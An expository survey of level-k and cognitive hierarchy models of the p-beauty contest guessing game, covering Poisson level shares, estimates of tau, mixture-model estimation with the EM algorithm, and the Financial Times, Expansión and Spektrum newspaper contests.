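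In the three newspaper contests, the algorithm found no peak at 50, few level-1 players and many seeds between 70 and 80, even though 33 was one of the most popular guesses. This happens because level-2 guesses have to fit between 0 and 44.4, so they are packed more densely than level-1 guesses, which spread up to 66.7. If seeds of 50 and 75 are equally common and the two levels have equal shares, a guess of 33.3 is one and a half times as likely to be two steps from 75 as one step from 50. Ballester and colleagues point out this tendency to assign people to higher levels.

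The newspaper result is therefore poor evidence that readers started from 75. In both team experiments the median starting point was 50. All three contests used p = 2/3, the only fraction at which two steps from 75 and one step from 50 give the same number. With p = 1/2 they would give 18.75 and 25. The data with six values of p can separate the two explanations, and in those data the algorithm found a peak at 50.

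The algorithm's level-0 group contains every guess that the seeds do not reproduce, including those of people who reasoned in ways the level-k model does not describe, so it also differs from the 15% to 20% of participants whose messages contained nothing strategic.

Ballester and colleagues also analysed a four-player game whose rules contained one fixed number, 80. About half of the players above level 0 had a seed of 80, and about 20% had a seed of 0. Players seem to start from whatever number the rules make prominent, which in the ordinary game is probably the middle of the interval.

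### Games without bounds

If that is right, removing the interval should move the starting point. The unbounded game that Benhabib and colleagues ran at the University of Pittsburgh is a test of this. With p = 2/3, the 40 subjects who played it first averaged about 14, far below Nagel's 36.73. None of them guessed a negative number, and 55% of their guesses were between 0 and 10, compared with fewer than 10% in Nagel's sessions. The researchers excluded guesses beyond 100 in either direction, which made up 1.4% of choices in the whole experiment.

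Iterated dominance cannot explain the drop, because without an upper limit there is no highest possible target and so no guess to eliminate. A starting point of 0 explains it easily, but then every level guesses 0, and a player's level can't be inferred from the guess. The subjects who guessed well above 0 must have started from some positive number, which the level-k model does not specify. A guess of 15 could be one step from 22.5 or two steps from 33.75, and the range has no midpoint that would make either start more likely.

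The unbounded game also allows negative values of p, which test the idea of steps better. When p is negative, a player who expects a positive average should choose a negative number, and a player who expects others to do that should choose a positive one. A mixture of levels would therefore produce guesses on both sides of 0. Benhabib and colleagues found that 44.7% of guesses were positive when p was negative, compared with 95.6% when p was positive.

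Earlier games also affected the starting point. In another version, each subject's target included a private random number from a distribution that everybody knew was centred on 0. Subjects who played this version first later made less scattered guesses in the plain unbounded game than subjects who began with the plain game, and their guesses were also lower when p was positive. They got no feedback between the games, so they could not have learned how others were guessing.

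## Beliefs spread over all lower levels

In the level-k model, a level-3 player believes that every other player is at level 2, and therefore that nobody chooses at random or stops after one step. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, players still underestimate one another, but they believe that the others are spread over all the lower levels.

Some players may well spread their beliefs over all lower levels. Wang and colleagues give their research assistants an example of level-2 reasoning for p = 2/3. In it, a player expects some people to choose 90 and others to respond with 60, and therefore suggests a number between 40 and 60.

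### The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model

The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

The only parameter, τ, is the average number of steps that players take. Level-0 players choose every number with equal probability. A player at a higher level ignores everyone at the same level or above and rescales the remaining shares so that they add up to 1. The probability that a level-k player gives to meeting a level-h player is therefore

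g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)], for h below k.

The player then makes a best response to this mixture, which in a large group means guessing p times the average it implies.

Camerer and colleagues argue that players overlook higher levels because people do not always recognise the brain's limits, and overlook others at their own level because people tend to be overconfident about their relative skill. They simply assume that players know the relative shares of the lower levels.

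Because level-0 players choose at random, the model gives every whole number from 0 to 100 a probability of at least f(0)/101. Researchers can therefore compare it with other models on a whole set of guesses, which they cannot do with the step-k rule.

### Why a Poisson distribution

The argument for the Poisson form is based on the effort each level requires. A level-k player has to do all the calculations of the lower levels and then combine the results, which takes more working memory at each level. So fewer and fewer players plausibly go on to the next step as k rises, and the ratio f(k)/f(k − 1) falls. If the ratio is proportional to 1/k, it equals τ/k for some constant τ, so level 1 has τ times as many players as level 0, level 2 has τ/2 times as many as level 1, and so on. Multiplying these ratios gives f(k) = f(0) × τ^k / k!, and the shares add up to 1 only if f(0) is e^(−τ).

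The argument supports a falling ratio but not 1/k in particular, since a ratio proportional to 1/k² would also fall. There is also little direct evidence on memory. Camerer and colleagues cite a finding by Devetag and Warglien that people who can remember longer strings of digits are somewhat more likely to eliminate dominated choices.

A better reason for using the Poisson form is that it loses little accuracy. Camerer and colleagues compared it with a seven-parameter version that estimates the share of each level separately. In four of five data sets, the Poisson form lowered the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed choices) by less than 1%. The five data sets appear to be the paper's matrix, market-entry and mixed-strategy games, not its guessing games. A loss of close to 1% can still be statistically significant. In one of these sets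 the log-likelihood is about −868, so 1% is nearly 9 points, and a standard test with six extra parameters rejects the simpler model at the 1% significance level once the loss exceeds 8.4.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, ran a more demanding comparison by scoring each model on games they had not used to fit it. They used data on 142 two-player games from ten earlier experiments and let players above level 0 make mistakes. A two-parameter cognitive hierarchy model with Poisson shares predicted about as well as a four-parameter version with free shares up to level 3. An eight-parameter version with free shares up to level 7 did only slightly better.

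### A worked example

Suppose p is 2/3 and τ is 1.5, the value Camerer and colleagues recommend as a general guess. A level-1 player believes everyone else is at level 0, so they expect an average of 50 and guess 33.3, as in the level-k model.

The two models differ from level 2 onwards. Level 0 contains 22.3% of the population and level 1 contains 33.5%, so a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. This player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player believes that about 28% are at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2, expects an average of 35.9 and guesses 23.9.

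| Level | Share of players | Cognitive hierarchy guess | Level-k guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 22.8 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 22.5 | 6.6 |

The cognitive hierarchy guesses bunch together because each further level accounts for only a few more players. A level-4 player's beliefs include the level-3 players, whom a level-3 player ignores, but they are only an eighth of the population, so the guess falls by about 1. As k rises, the guess approaches a lower limit of about 22.3, which is also the target, since the average guess of the whole population is 33.5 and the target is two-thirds of that. Players at high levels ignore almost nobody, so they are nearly right about the average and gain almost nothing from thinking further.

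In the level-k model, more thinking can make a player's beliefs less accurate. With the same shares of players at each level, level-k players would average 30.3 and the target would be 20.2. A level-2 player's choice would be 2 away from the target, a level-3 player's 5.4 away and a level-4 player's more than 10 away. Camerer and colleagues count this against the level-k model.

However, bunching makes the levels hard to tell apart. Players at levels 3, 4 and 5 all guess between 22 and 24, so a guess of 23 could come from any of them.

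Nagel's first-round data raise a more serious problem. With τ = 1.5, level-2 players, a quarter of the population, should guess 17.5 when p is 1/2, 26.7 when p is 2/3 and 80 when p is 4/3. All three guesses lie in the gaps between her neighbourhoods for steps 1 and 2, where few of her subjects guessed when p was below 1. With p = 2/3, the level-2 guess falls to 25, the upper edge of the step-2 neighbourhood, only when τ reaches 3.

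Other mixtures of beliefs would give other guesses. Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types*, write a player's beliefs as a matrix. The bottom row holds the shares the player expects at each lower level, and the rows above hold the beliefs that the player attributes to those levels. A level-3 player's bottom row is 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 in a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 2, and 0, 0, 1 in the level-k model. For any such beliefs, a level-k guess must lie between p^k times the starting point and p times the starting point, so with p = 2/3 and a start of 50, a level-3 player could guess anything from 14.8 to 33.3. Mixed beliefs can therefore explain guesses in Nagel's gaps, but a model makes a testable prediction about where guesses cluster only if it restricts those beliefs, as the Poisson form does.

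### Estimates of τ

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game data, each time choosing the value that brought the predicted average closest to the actual one. The estimates have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (The paper's introduction gives 1.61 as the median, but it is the mean of the 24 values in the paper's table.) About half of the 90% confidence intervals include 1.5.

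Because τ is chosen to match the average guess, a close match to that average is not evidence for the model. The spread of the guesses and the most common guess are better tests.

| Group | Average guess | τ | Standard deviation: actual, predicted | Most common guess: actual, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board | 42.6 | 0.5 | 23.4, 24.3 | 33, 34 |
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 | 18.8, 20.2 | 33, 34 |
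| Nagel's students, p = 2/3 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 20.0, 19.4 | 25, 34 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 | 18.6, 16.3 | 33, 34 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 | 16.1, 11.4 | 22, 26 |
| Newspaper readers | 23.0 | 3.0 | 20.2, 10.6 | 1, 24 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 | 21.8, 9.2 | 0, 16 |

The model matches the spread of guesses well when τ is below about 2. It does badly for newspaper readers and game theorists, many of whom chose 0 or 1. With τ = 3, only 5% of players are at level 0, and the rest guess between about 16 and 33. The model has no type that chooses the equilibrium, so it can match a low average only by lowering everyone's guesses together.

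Estimates of τ range from 0 to 4.9. They are close to 0 in games with p = 1.1 and p = 1.3, in which players had trouble seeing that they should choose very high numbers. Groups with more analytical training tend to have higher values, which fits the idea that thinking takes them less effort. Larger prizes may also raise τ. In a game whose equilibrium was 72, the estimate was 4.90 when the stakes were $4 per person per round and 2.00 when they were $1 (the paper's text gives 5.01 and 2.51). But only 14 people played for the higher stakes, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

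Camerer and colleagues also fitted the model game by game to their matrix, entry and mixed-strategy games. The median τ was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21, so they suggest 1.5 for games without data. Wright and Leyton-Brown disagree, finding that τ was almost certainly between 0.70 and 0.76 in their ten data sets (their introduction gives a lower range, 0.51 to 0.59). A value of 0.73 would put 48% of players at level 0.

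The gap comes partly from how the model treats mistakes. It assumes that everyone above level 0 best responds perfectly, so it can account for an odd choice only by assigning it to level 0. When Wright and Leyton-Brown allowed for noisy choices, τ rose to 1.12, which still puts a third of players at level 0. Most of their games offered only three choices, so these values may not apply to a guessing game with 101 choices.

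The 2004 model remains a standard benchmark. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, used it with τ = 1.5 to predict how people would play 1,500 new games, adapted from one in which players request an amount of money and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than their opponent. Their own predictions came from a language model instructed to reason at various levels. In the average game, these predictions gave people's actual choices 1.48 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times as much as a symmetric Nash equilibrium. The cognitive hierarchy model therefore did no better than equilibrium on these games, although it had done much better on most of the games in the 2004 paper.

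### The two-player game

With two players and p below 1, 0 is the dominant choice, so the model predicts that every player at level 1 or above will choose exactly 0. When τ = 1.5, they make up 78% of players.

Zeros are more common with two players than with three, but Camerer and colleagues concede that they are far less common than the model predicts. In Grosskopf and Nagel's experiment, a tenth of first-year students chose 0. Matching that share requires a τ of about 0.1, which would put about 90% of the students at level 0. Economists who played the game at conferences also chose numbers well above 0.

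New data in the 2004 paper show the same difficulty. Groups of 24 Caltech students played games with two and with three players, and their average guesses were almost identical (21.7 and 21.5). The estimated τ was 0.8 for two players and 1.8 for three. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the students reasoned a full step less in the easier, two-player game. A simpler explanation is that many of them approached both games the same way, not noticing that 0 always wins or ties with two players.

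Changing the distribution of levels would not solve this problem, because 0 is the best choice whatever a player believes about the opponent. The level-k model makes the same wrong prediction, so the failure counts against the assumption that players above level 0 make best responses. Someone who expects an average of 50 and multiplies it by 2/3 will guess 33 in both games. This is close to a best response with many players but a mistake with two. Guesses near 33 in large groups may come from people who follow this rule of thumb without working out which number is most likely to win.

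### Players who recognise their equals

In both the level-k and the cognitive hierarchy model, all players above level 0 believe that they have thought further than everyone else. Letting them believe that some others are at their own level makes the model harder to solve, because a player's best guess then depends on what those others guess. Camerer and colleagues tried this version on five data sets and found that it fitted worse.

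Koriyama and Ozkes (2020), in *Inclusive Cognitive Hierarchy*, argue that models should let players believe some others reason at their own level. After their jury-voting experiment with 140 participants, 96% said they had at least sometimes expected others to reason as they did, though they had no financial incentive to answer carefully.

In this inclusive model, a level-k player's beliefs cover levels 0 to k. With τ = 1.5 and p = 2/3, a level-1 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The guess x must therefore satisfy

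x = 2/3 × (0.4 × 50 + 0.6x),

which gives 22.2. Levels 2 and 3 guess 19.3 and 18.4. Nobody above level 0 guesses near 33, and a level-1 player would do so only if τ were close to 0. This is a serious weakness in a model of the guessing game, where 33 is one of the most popular numbers.

Koriyama and Ozkes nevertheless report that the inclusive model fits guessing-game data best. They matched each model to the average guess in seven groups and compared the predicted standard deviations with the actual ones. For laboratory subjects, the actual standard deviation was 19.6, and the predictions were 12.4 for level-k, 9.6 for the cognitive hierarchy and 12.9 for the inclusive model. For newspaper readers, the actual figure was 20.2, and the predictions were 12.1, 7.7 and 14.3.

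The level-k and cognitive hierarchy predictions assume that every level-0 player chooses exactly 50. Camerer and colleagues instead assumed that level-0 players choose at random, and predicted a standard deviation of 19.4 for Nagel's students, whose actual standard deviation was 20.0. The underestimated spread for laboratory subjects therefore comes mostly from fixing level-0 choices at 50, and it is weak evidence that players think about others at their own level. For newspaper readers, however, the cognitive hierarchy model greatly underestimates the spread even with random level-0 choices.

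Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, use a simpler mixture. In its basic version, a player believes that each opponent is naive with probability λ and otherwise reasons exactly as the player does. If naive players average 50, the guess is 50pλ / (1 − p(1 − λ)). With p = 2/3, this is 33.3 when λ is 1, 25 when λ is 0.5 and 0 when λ is 0, so a single parameter spans the range from level 1 to equilibrium. The model did well in several other games, but Levin and Zhang found "no winners" in guessing-game data from Gill and Prowse (2016). The simplest versions of their model and of level-k predicted those guesses poorly, and equilibrium did much worse. They also acknowledge that their model cannot explain mistakes in games with a dominant choice, so it has the same problem with two players.

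### Replacing the Poisson form

In the Poisson form, one parameter sets both the share of players who don't reason strategically and the depth of reasoning among those who do. Wright and Leyton-Brown, whose fitted models have many players at level 0, separate the two in a later paper, *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016). Their "Spike-Poisson" distribution sets the level-0 share separately and keeps the Poisson shape for the other levels.

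*A generalized cognitive hierarchy model of games* (Chong, Ho and Camerer, 2016) changes players' beliefs about the levels instead of the levels' actual shares. Players raise the share of each lower level to a power α, then rescale the results to sum to 1. When α is 1, this is the cognitive hierarchy model. As α grows, players increasingly overestimate the share of the most common lower level, and in the extreme case they believe that everyone belongs to it. With τ = 1.5 the most common level is level 1, so in the extreme case all players from level 2 upwards would guess 22.2 when p is 2/3. This would explain two sharp peaks, at 33 and 22, without a third at 15.

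They also assume that level-0 players prefer choices that never give the lowest payoff, whatever the opponent does. The new model fitted better than both the cognitive hierarchy and level-k models in 55 games from four data sets. It would not help with the two-player guessing game, because 0 is the only choice there that never gives the lowest payoff, so the model would predict that even level-0 players favour it.

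Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Illusion*, propose that people mostly meet others who reason about as far as they do. In their model, a level-k player multiplies the share of each lower level h by w^(k − h), where w is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how widely people see beyond their own circle. They call this number p, which is unrelated to the fraction in the guessing game. When w is 1, players have cognitive hierarchy beliefs, and as w approaches 0, their beliefs approach those of the level-k model.

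If the true shares are Poisson, players hold the same beliefs as in a cognitive hierarchy with an average of τ/w steps. For example, with τ = 1.5 and w = 0.5, a level-2 player believes that 25% of the others are at level 0 and 75% at level 1. When p is 2/3, this player guesses 25, as would a level-2 player in an ordinary cognitive hierarchy with τ = 3. The positions of the peaks therefore identify only the ratio τ/w, and separating the two parameters requires an estimate of how many players are at each level.

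## Estimating the shares of levels from first-round guesses

Researchers can make a first estimate of how many players are at each level by counting the guesses in Nagel's neighbourhoods around each step. Each guess counts fully toward one level or not at all. With p = 2/3, a guess of 30 adds one player to level 1, while a guess of 28 adds nobody to any level. A finite mixture model instead divides each guess among the levels, according to how likely each level is to have produced it. *The Experimetrics of Depth of Reasoning Models* (Moffatt, 2020) is a survey of estimation methods in which mixtures play a central part.

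### The likelihood

Level-k players aim at the number the model predicts for them but miss it by varying amounts. Their guesses therefore follow a density f_k, which is high near the predicted number and low far from it. Random players choose evenly between 0 and 100, so their density f_0 is 1/100 everywhere. If π_k is the share of players of each type, the density of guesses in the whole population is

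f(x) = π_0 f_0(x) + π_1 f_1(x) + … + π_K f_K(x),

and the shares add up to 1. If people guess independently, the likelihood of a set of guesses is the product of f(x) over all of them. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms:

log L = log f(x_1) + log f(x_2) + … + log f(x_n).

The researcher looks for the shares, and often also the centres and widths of the densities, that make this sum as large as possible.

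The random component stops a single odd guess from ruining the fit. Suppose level-1 guesses follow a normal distribution around 33.3 with a standard deviation of 4, and level-2 guesses center on a lower number. Without random players, one guess of 95 would lower the log-likelihood by more than 120 points. If a third of players choose at random, the same guess lowers it by less than 6. Nagel and colleagues refitted their mixture without the random component, and the fit became significantly worse.

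### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

Estimating the shares would only require counting if the researcher knew each player's level, and working out each player's probable level would be easy if the researcher knew the shares and densities. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two problems. Ballester and colleagues used a version of it to recover starting points.

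1. Choose starting values for the shares and the densities.
2. For every guess, calculate the probability that each type produced it. For type k this weight is π_k f_k(x), divided by the sum of the same product over all types.
3. Replace each share with the average of its weights over all the guesses. If the centres and widths are free, re-estimate each density from all the guesses, counting each guess in proportion to its weight.
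4. Return to step 2 with the new values, and stop when they hardly change.

Suppose, for example, that a player guesses 28 in a game with p = 2/3, and that the model has three types: random players, level 1 players with guesses centred on 33.3, and level 2 players with guesses centred on 22.2. Guesses at both levels are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, and each type starts with a third of the players.

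| Type | Share | Density at 28 | Share × density | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/3 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 | 11.6% |
| Level 1 | 1/3 | 0.0410 | 0.0137 | 47.6% |
| Level 2 | 1/3 | 0.0351 | 0.0117 | 40.8% |

The guess is slightly closer to 33.3 than to 22.2, so level 1 gets slightly more of its weight. As an example of updating the shares, suppose the other four players guessed 22, 33, 60 and 80.

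| Guess | Random | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 89.4% |
| 28 | 11.6% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| 33 | 8.9% | 88.7% | 2.4% |
| 60 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| New share | 45.9% | 27.6% | 26.5% |

The two high guesses have raised the random share, which changes the weights the algorithm assigns to the guess of 28. On the next pass, the weights are 18% random, 45% level 1 and 37% level 2.

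If the centres are free, they move too. Each new centre is a weighted average of the guesses, which gives 31.1 for level 1 and 24.0 for level 2. Both have moved towards the guess of 28, because that guess counts partly towards each level.

No pass can lower the log-likelihood, but the algorithm can converge to a local maximum, so Ballester and colleagues restarted theirs from many random values.

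### What the researcher has to choose

The researcher can fix the centres or let the algorithm estimate them. Dale Stahl, an economist who fitted a mixture to Nagel's data in 1996, fixed them at 50 × p^k. This makes the levels easy to interpret, but a group whose guesses bunch elsewhere will then appear to contain many random players. Estimating the centres avoids this problem, but a component may settle at a value the theory doesn't predict. The estimated centres also have to be far enough apart to be told apart in the data.

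The estimated shares depend on the width of each density. If the standard deviation in the worked example is 2 instead of 4, the guess of 28 becomes 53% random, 30% level 1 and 16% level 2. With narrower densities, more of the weight on guesses between the steps goes to the random type and less to the levels. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, faced the same trade-off when they classified players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If they tolerated too little error, few people fitted any level, and if they tolerated too much, levels 1 and 2 overlapped. They chose the tolerance that put the most people in exactly one of the two levels. This is a sensible convention, but it doesn't measure how much error people make.

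Stated beliefs suggest that the density for each level's guesses in the guessing game should be wide. With p = 2/3, the level-0 beliefs that Wang and colleagues collected had a standard deviation of 21.3. If level-1 players multiply such beliefs by 2/3, their guesses should have a standard deviation of about 14. A narrow density at 33.3 would then cover mainly the players who started from exactly 50.

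The shape of the density also affects the estimated shares. A normal density is symmetric, so it suits errors around 33.3 but not near 0, where guesses can only be too high.

The remaining choice is the number of components. Adding one to a mixture can't make its best log-likelihood worse, so researchers penalise extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), for example, is 2q − 2 log L, where q is the number of estimated parameters, and a lower value is better. Even a real gain in fit may not support the theory. Rasooly (2021), in *Going... going... wrong*, added levels to a mixture fitted to auction bids until the model began to cycle, with further levels repeating earlier ones. The resulting level-k model fitted better than equilibrium, but in one type of auction it put most of the probability on level 32, some on level 1 and none in between, which is an implausible description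 of how people think.

### Small groups with four values of p

Ho and colleagues estimated shares from an experiment with 277 subjects, in 27 groups of three and 28 groups of seven. Subjects chose numbers from 0 to 100 when p was 0.7 or 0.9, and from 100 to 200 when p was 1.1 or 1.3.

In their first-period model, level-0 players choose from a normal distribution truncated at the ends of the interval, whose mean and variance are free. Higher levels reason as in the level-k model, so the mean and variance of each depend only on those of the level below. The researchers therefore estimate only two parameters for the densities, plus the shares. Unlike Nagel's test, this method doesn't assume a starting point of 50, but the same starting point has to fit every level.

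When p was below 1, the median subject took two steps of iterated dominance. These steps differ from levels because they start from the top of the interval. With p = 0.7, a guess that survives exactly two rounds of elimination lies between 34.3 and 49, and a level-1 player who starts from 50 guesses 35. A player who appears to take two steps of dominance may therefore be at level 1 or below.

In the mixture, levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 each had at least 10% of the players. The guesses can support this finding much better for some values of p than for others, as the predicted numbers show. (They assume a start in the middle of the interval and ignore the effect of a player's own guess.)

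| p | Interval | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0–100 | 35 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| 0.9 | 0–100 | 45 | 40.5 | 36.5 |
| 1.1 | 100–200 | 165 | 181.5 | 199.7 |
| 1.3 | 100–200 | 195 | 200 | 200 |

With p = 0.9, the levels' choices are only four or five numbers apart, so any realistic amount of error makes them hard to tell apart. With p = 1.3, levels 2 and 3 make the same choice. Most of the information for distinguishing level 2 players from level 3 players therefore comes from the games with p = 0.7 and p = 1.1.

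Small groups also make the shares harder to estimate, because each guess noticeably moves the target. If p = 0.7 and a player expects the others to average 50, the guess that hits the target is 30.4 in a group of three, 33.3 in a group of seven and 35 in a very large group. If a researcher expects level-1 guesses at 35 but some players allow for their own effect on the target, those players' guesses will look like errors or like a mixture of levels 1 and 2.

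Nagel and colleagues thought the model was too restrictive because it ties every level's mean and variance to those of level 0. They also found the results very sensitive to what players believe about one another, and wrote that the analysis gives very different shares if players differ in self-confidence. This second objection applies to any mixture whose centres come from a model of beliefs, including the cognitive hierarchy.

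### The newspaper contests

Mixtures with free centres need a lot of data, and the three newspaper contests provided it. The economist Richard Thaler ran one in the *Financial Times* in June 1997, while Bosch-Domènech and Nagel were running another in *Expansión*. Neither side knew of the other's plans. Reinhard Selten and Nagel ran the third in *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* five months later.

The *Financial Times* required readers to choose whole numbers and explain their choice in up to 25 words, because its lawyer thought that a contest with decimals would be pure luck and therefore unlawful gambling. The paper also printed an example in which five people choose 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and the person who chose 20 wins. Guesses above 50 were much rarer there than in the other two contests, and Nagel and colleagues suspect that the example pushed readers towards low numbers. Once they removed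 the guesses above 50, the British and German distributions were statistically indistinguishable, although the British readers were mostly in business and the German readers mostly interested in science. *Expansión* advertised its contest for several days and drew 3,696 entries, the most of the three.

The researchers also had little control over what readers did before they entered. Some readers tried to get friends to submit 100, which would raise the target and help the organiser win. Guesses of 100 were more common than expected. A few readers ran their own experiments. Half of the 21 *Spektrum* readers who mentioned doing so guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. The winning number fell in that range in all three contests. One reader collected answers from 150 people in an internet newsgroup, found a winning number of 14.81, entered 14.2 and narrowly lost to 14.7.

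With p = 2/3 the level-3 guess is 14.8, so a mixture model would classify these entries as three steps of reasoning, even though the readers had measured what other people do.

### Two mixtures fitted to the same guesses

Nagel and colleagues combined the newspaper entries with 14 smaller experiments, including the one in the newsgroup, for more than 8,500 guesses with p = 2/3. Their 1999 mixture model had a uniform density for random players and truncated normal densities for levels 1, 2 and 3, with free means and variances. The equilibrium type had a normal density with its mean fixed at 1 and its variance at 25.

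The same four researchers later replaced the normal densities. Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues (2010), in *A Finite Mixture Analysis of Beauty-Contest Data Using Generalized Beta Distributions*, gave each type above level 0 a beta density on an interval of 20 numbers. If u is a guess's position within the interval, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the density is proportional to

u^(α−1) × (1 − u)^(β−1).

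The two shape parameters, α and β, are free, and step 3 of the algorithm re-estimates them. Depending on their values, the density can be a symmetric hump, skewed to one side, or concentrated at one end, and this last shape suits guesses near 0. When both parameters are 1, the density is flat, so the same family includes the random type.

The intervals are 23.3 to 43.3 for level 1, 12.2 to 32.2 for level 2 and 0 to 20 for the equilibrium type, called level infinity. The width of 20 comes from newspaper readers' comments, because readers who described reasoning at a given level guessed no more than 10 away from its predicted number. Fewer than 5% described level-3 reasoning, so the first model had four components and no level 3. Adding a fifth component didn't improve the AIC.

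The estimated centres were close to their predicted values. Across the six groups of subjects, the level 1 centre was between 32.7 and 34.2, and the level 2 centre was between 20.1 and 23.2. For the newspapers alone, the centres were 33.36 and 22.80, compared with predictions of 33.33 and 22.22. Because each interval is centred on its prediction, no centre could have been more than 10 away from it. The 1999 estimates are a stronger test because the means had no such limits, and they were still 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5 for the newspapers.

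Bosch-Domènech and colleagues also compared a model with a start of 100 and five components to one with a start of 50 and four components. The model starting at 100 had a worse AIC in every group. The gap was 231 for the newspapers, but only 4 for the laboratory students and 2 for one of the student groups, so the evidence against a start of 100 comes mostly from the newspaper readers.

The shares are much less settled than the centres. The table sets the 1999 and 2010 estimates side by side. (The two papers attach the labels "classroom" and "take-home" to the two Pompeu Fabra student groups in opposite ways, so the table identifies these groups by size.)

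| Group | Density | Random | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium type | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 86 | Normal | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% | −361.4 |
| | Beta | 50% | 21% | 25% | none | 4% | −363.7 |
| Students, 119 | Normal | 23% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 7% | −478.8 |
| | Beta | 23% | 18% | 35% | none | 24% | −480.4 |
| Students, 138 | Normal | 31% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 14% | −557.9 |
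| | Beta | 38% | 15% | 24% | none | 23% | −541.0 |
| Theorists, 146 | Normal | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% | −544.2 |
| | Beta | 21% | 8% | 9% | none | 62% | −487.3 |
| Newsgroup, 150 | Normal | 25% | 12% | 19% | 13% | 30% | −593.9 |
| | Beta | 26% | 12% | 26% | none | 37% | −515.8 |
| Newspapers, 7,889 | Normal | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% | −32,045.2 |
| | Beta | 30% | 9% | 22% | none | 39% | −31,517.8 |

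Some differences between groups are too large for the choice of density to explain. Under either mixture, game theorists were far more likely than laboratory students to guess near 0. The newspaper shares also change little between the two mixtures. The beta mixture puts 39% at level infinity, while the normal mixture puts 12% at level 3 and 27% at equilibrium, which add up to 39%.

In the small groups, the estimated shares depend heavily on the choice of mixture. For the 86 laboratory students, the two mixtures fit almost equally well, but one assigns a third of the students to the random type and the other assigns half. The fits are also nearly equal for the group of 119, but level 2 has 12% of the students in one mixture and 35% in the other. The beta mixture has no level 3 and its level-2 centre for this group is 20.1, which suggests that it merged students who guessed about 15 with students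 who guessed about 22. The 95% confidence intervals for small groups are about 10 percentage points either way, but they are valid only if the mixture is right, and changing the mixture moves a share by up to 23 points.

The laboratory result arises because the two mixtures treat high guesses differently. In the beta mixture, only random players can guess above 43.3, so the number of such guesses largely determines the random share. In the normal mixture, level 1 has a standard deviation of 6.5 for this group, so it can account for many of the guesses in the forties.

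### What the fitted components contain

The beta mixture fits the newspaper guesses about 527 log-likelihood points better than the normal mixture, with fewer components, and much of the difference probably comes from how the two treat popular numbers. The level-1 density for the newspapers has a standard deviation of only 0.37, so it covers people who wrote 33 or 33.3 and almost nobody else. A guess of 35 falls outside both this density and the level-2 interval, so the model classifies it as random.

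The spike also changes how the model classifies a guess of 28. In the worked example, this guess was more likely to come from level 1 than from level 2. The published estimates for the whole sample give it weights of about 80% on level 2, 20% on random choice and almost none on level 1. The 1999 estimates for the newspapers give nearly the same weights. People who started from 42 and took one step would therefore raise the estimated share of level 2, and if many did so, the 9% estimate for level 1 is too low.

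Bosch-Domènech and colleagues found that the spread of guesses increases from level 1 to level 2 to level infinity. They suggested that people who think further become more aware of the game's complexity and expect others' choices to be more scattered. A simpler explanation is that level-1 players multiply by 2/3 once and can easily write down 33, while level-2 players multiply twice, get 22.2, and have more room to round or hedge.

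Level infinity is the hardest component to interpret. Its mean is 6.65 and its standard deviation is 6.5, which is larger than the 5.8 for guesses spread evenly from 0 to 20. Only about 13% of newspaper entrants chose the equilibrium, so most of the 39% in this component did not. They include readers who worked out the equilibrium but guessed higher because they expected others not to, readers who stopped at level 3, and readers who had run their own experiments. Bosch-Domènech and colleagues conclude that most players who reach level 3 go on to the equilibrium. Their component can't show that, because it covers both the level-3 guess of 14.8 and the equilibrium of 0.

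### Shares across the studies

For Nagel's students, the cognitive hierarchy model's estimate of τ = 1.1 implies 33% at level 0, 37% at level 1, 20% at level 2 and 7% at level 3. These shares are close to the normal mixture's 34%, 38%, 18% and 10% for a laboratory group made up mostly of the same students. For newspaper readers, the cognitive hierarchy model puts 5% at level 0, far below the nearly 30% in both mixtures. The mixtures include an equilibrium type, which the cognitive hierarchy model lacks, so they can match the readers' low average guess with many random players and many who guess near 0.

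All these estimates spread players over several levels, and guesses near level 3 are usually less common than guesses near levels 1 and 2. The estimates agree much less on the share of random players, because the mixture models assume that random players guess uniformly from 0 to 100. Someone who guesses without reasoning but prefers low numbers, or copies the 20 in a printed example, raises the estimated share of one of the levels instead.

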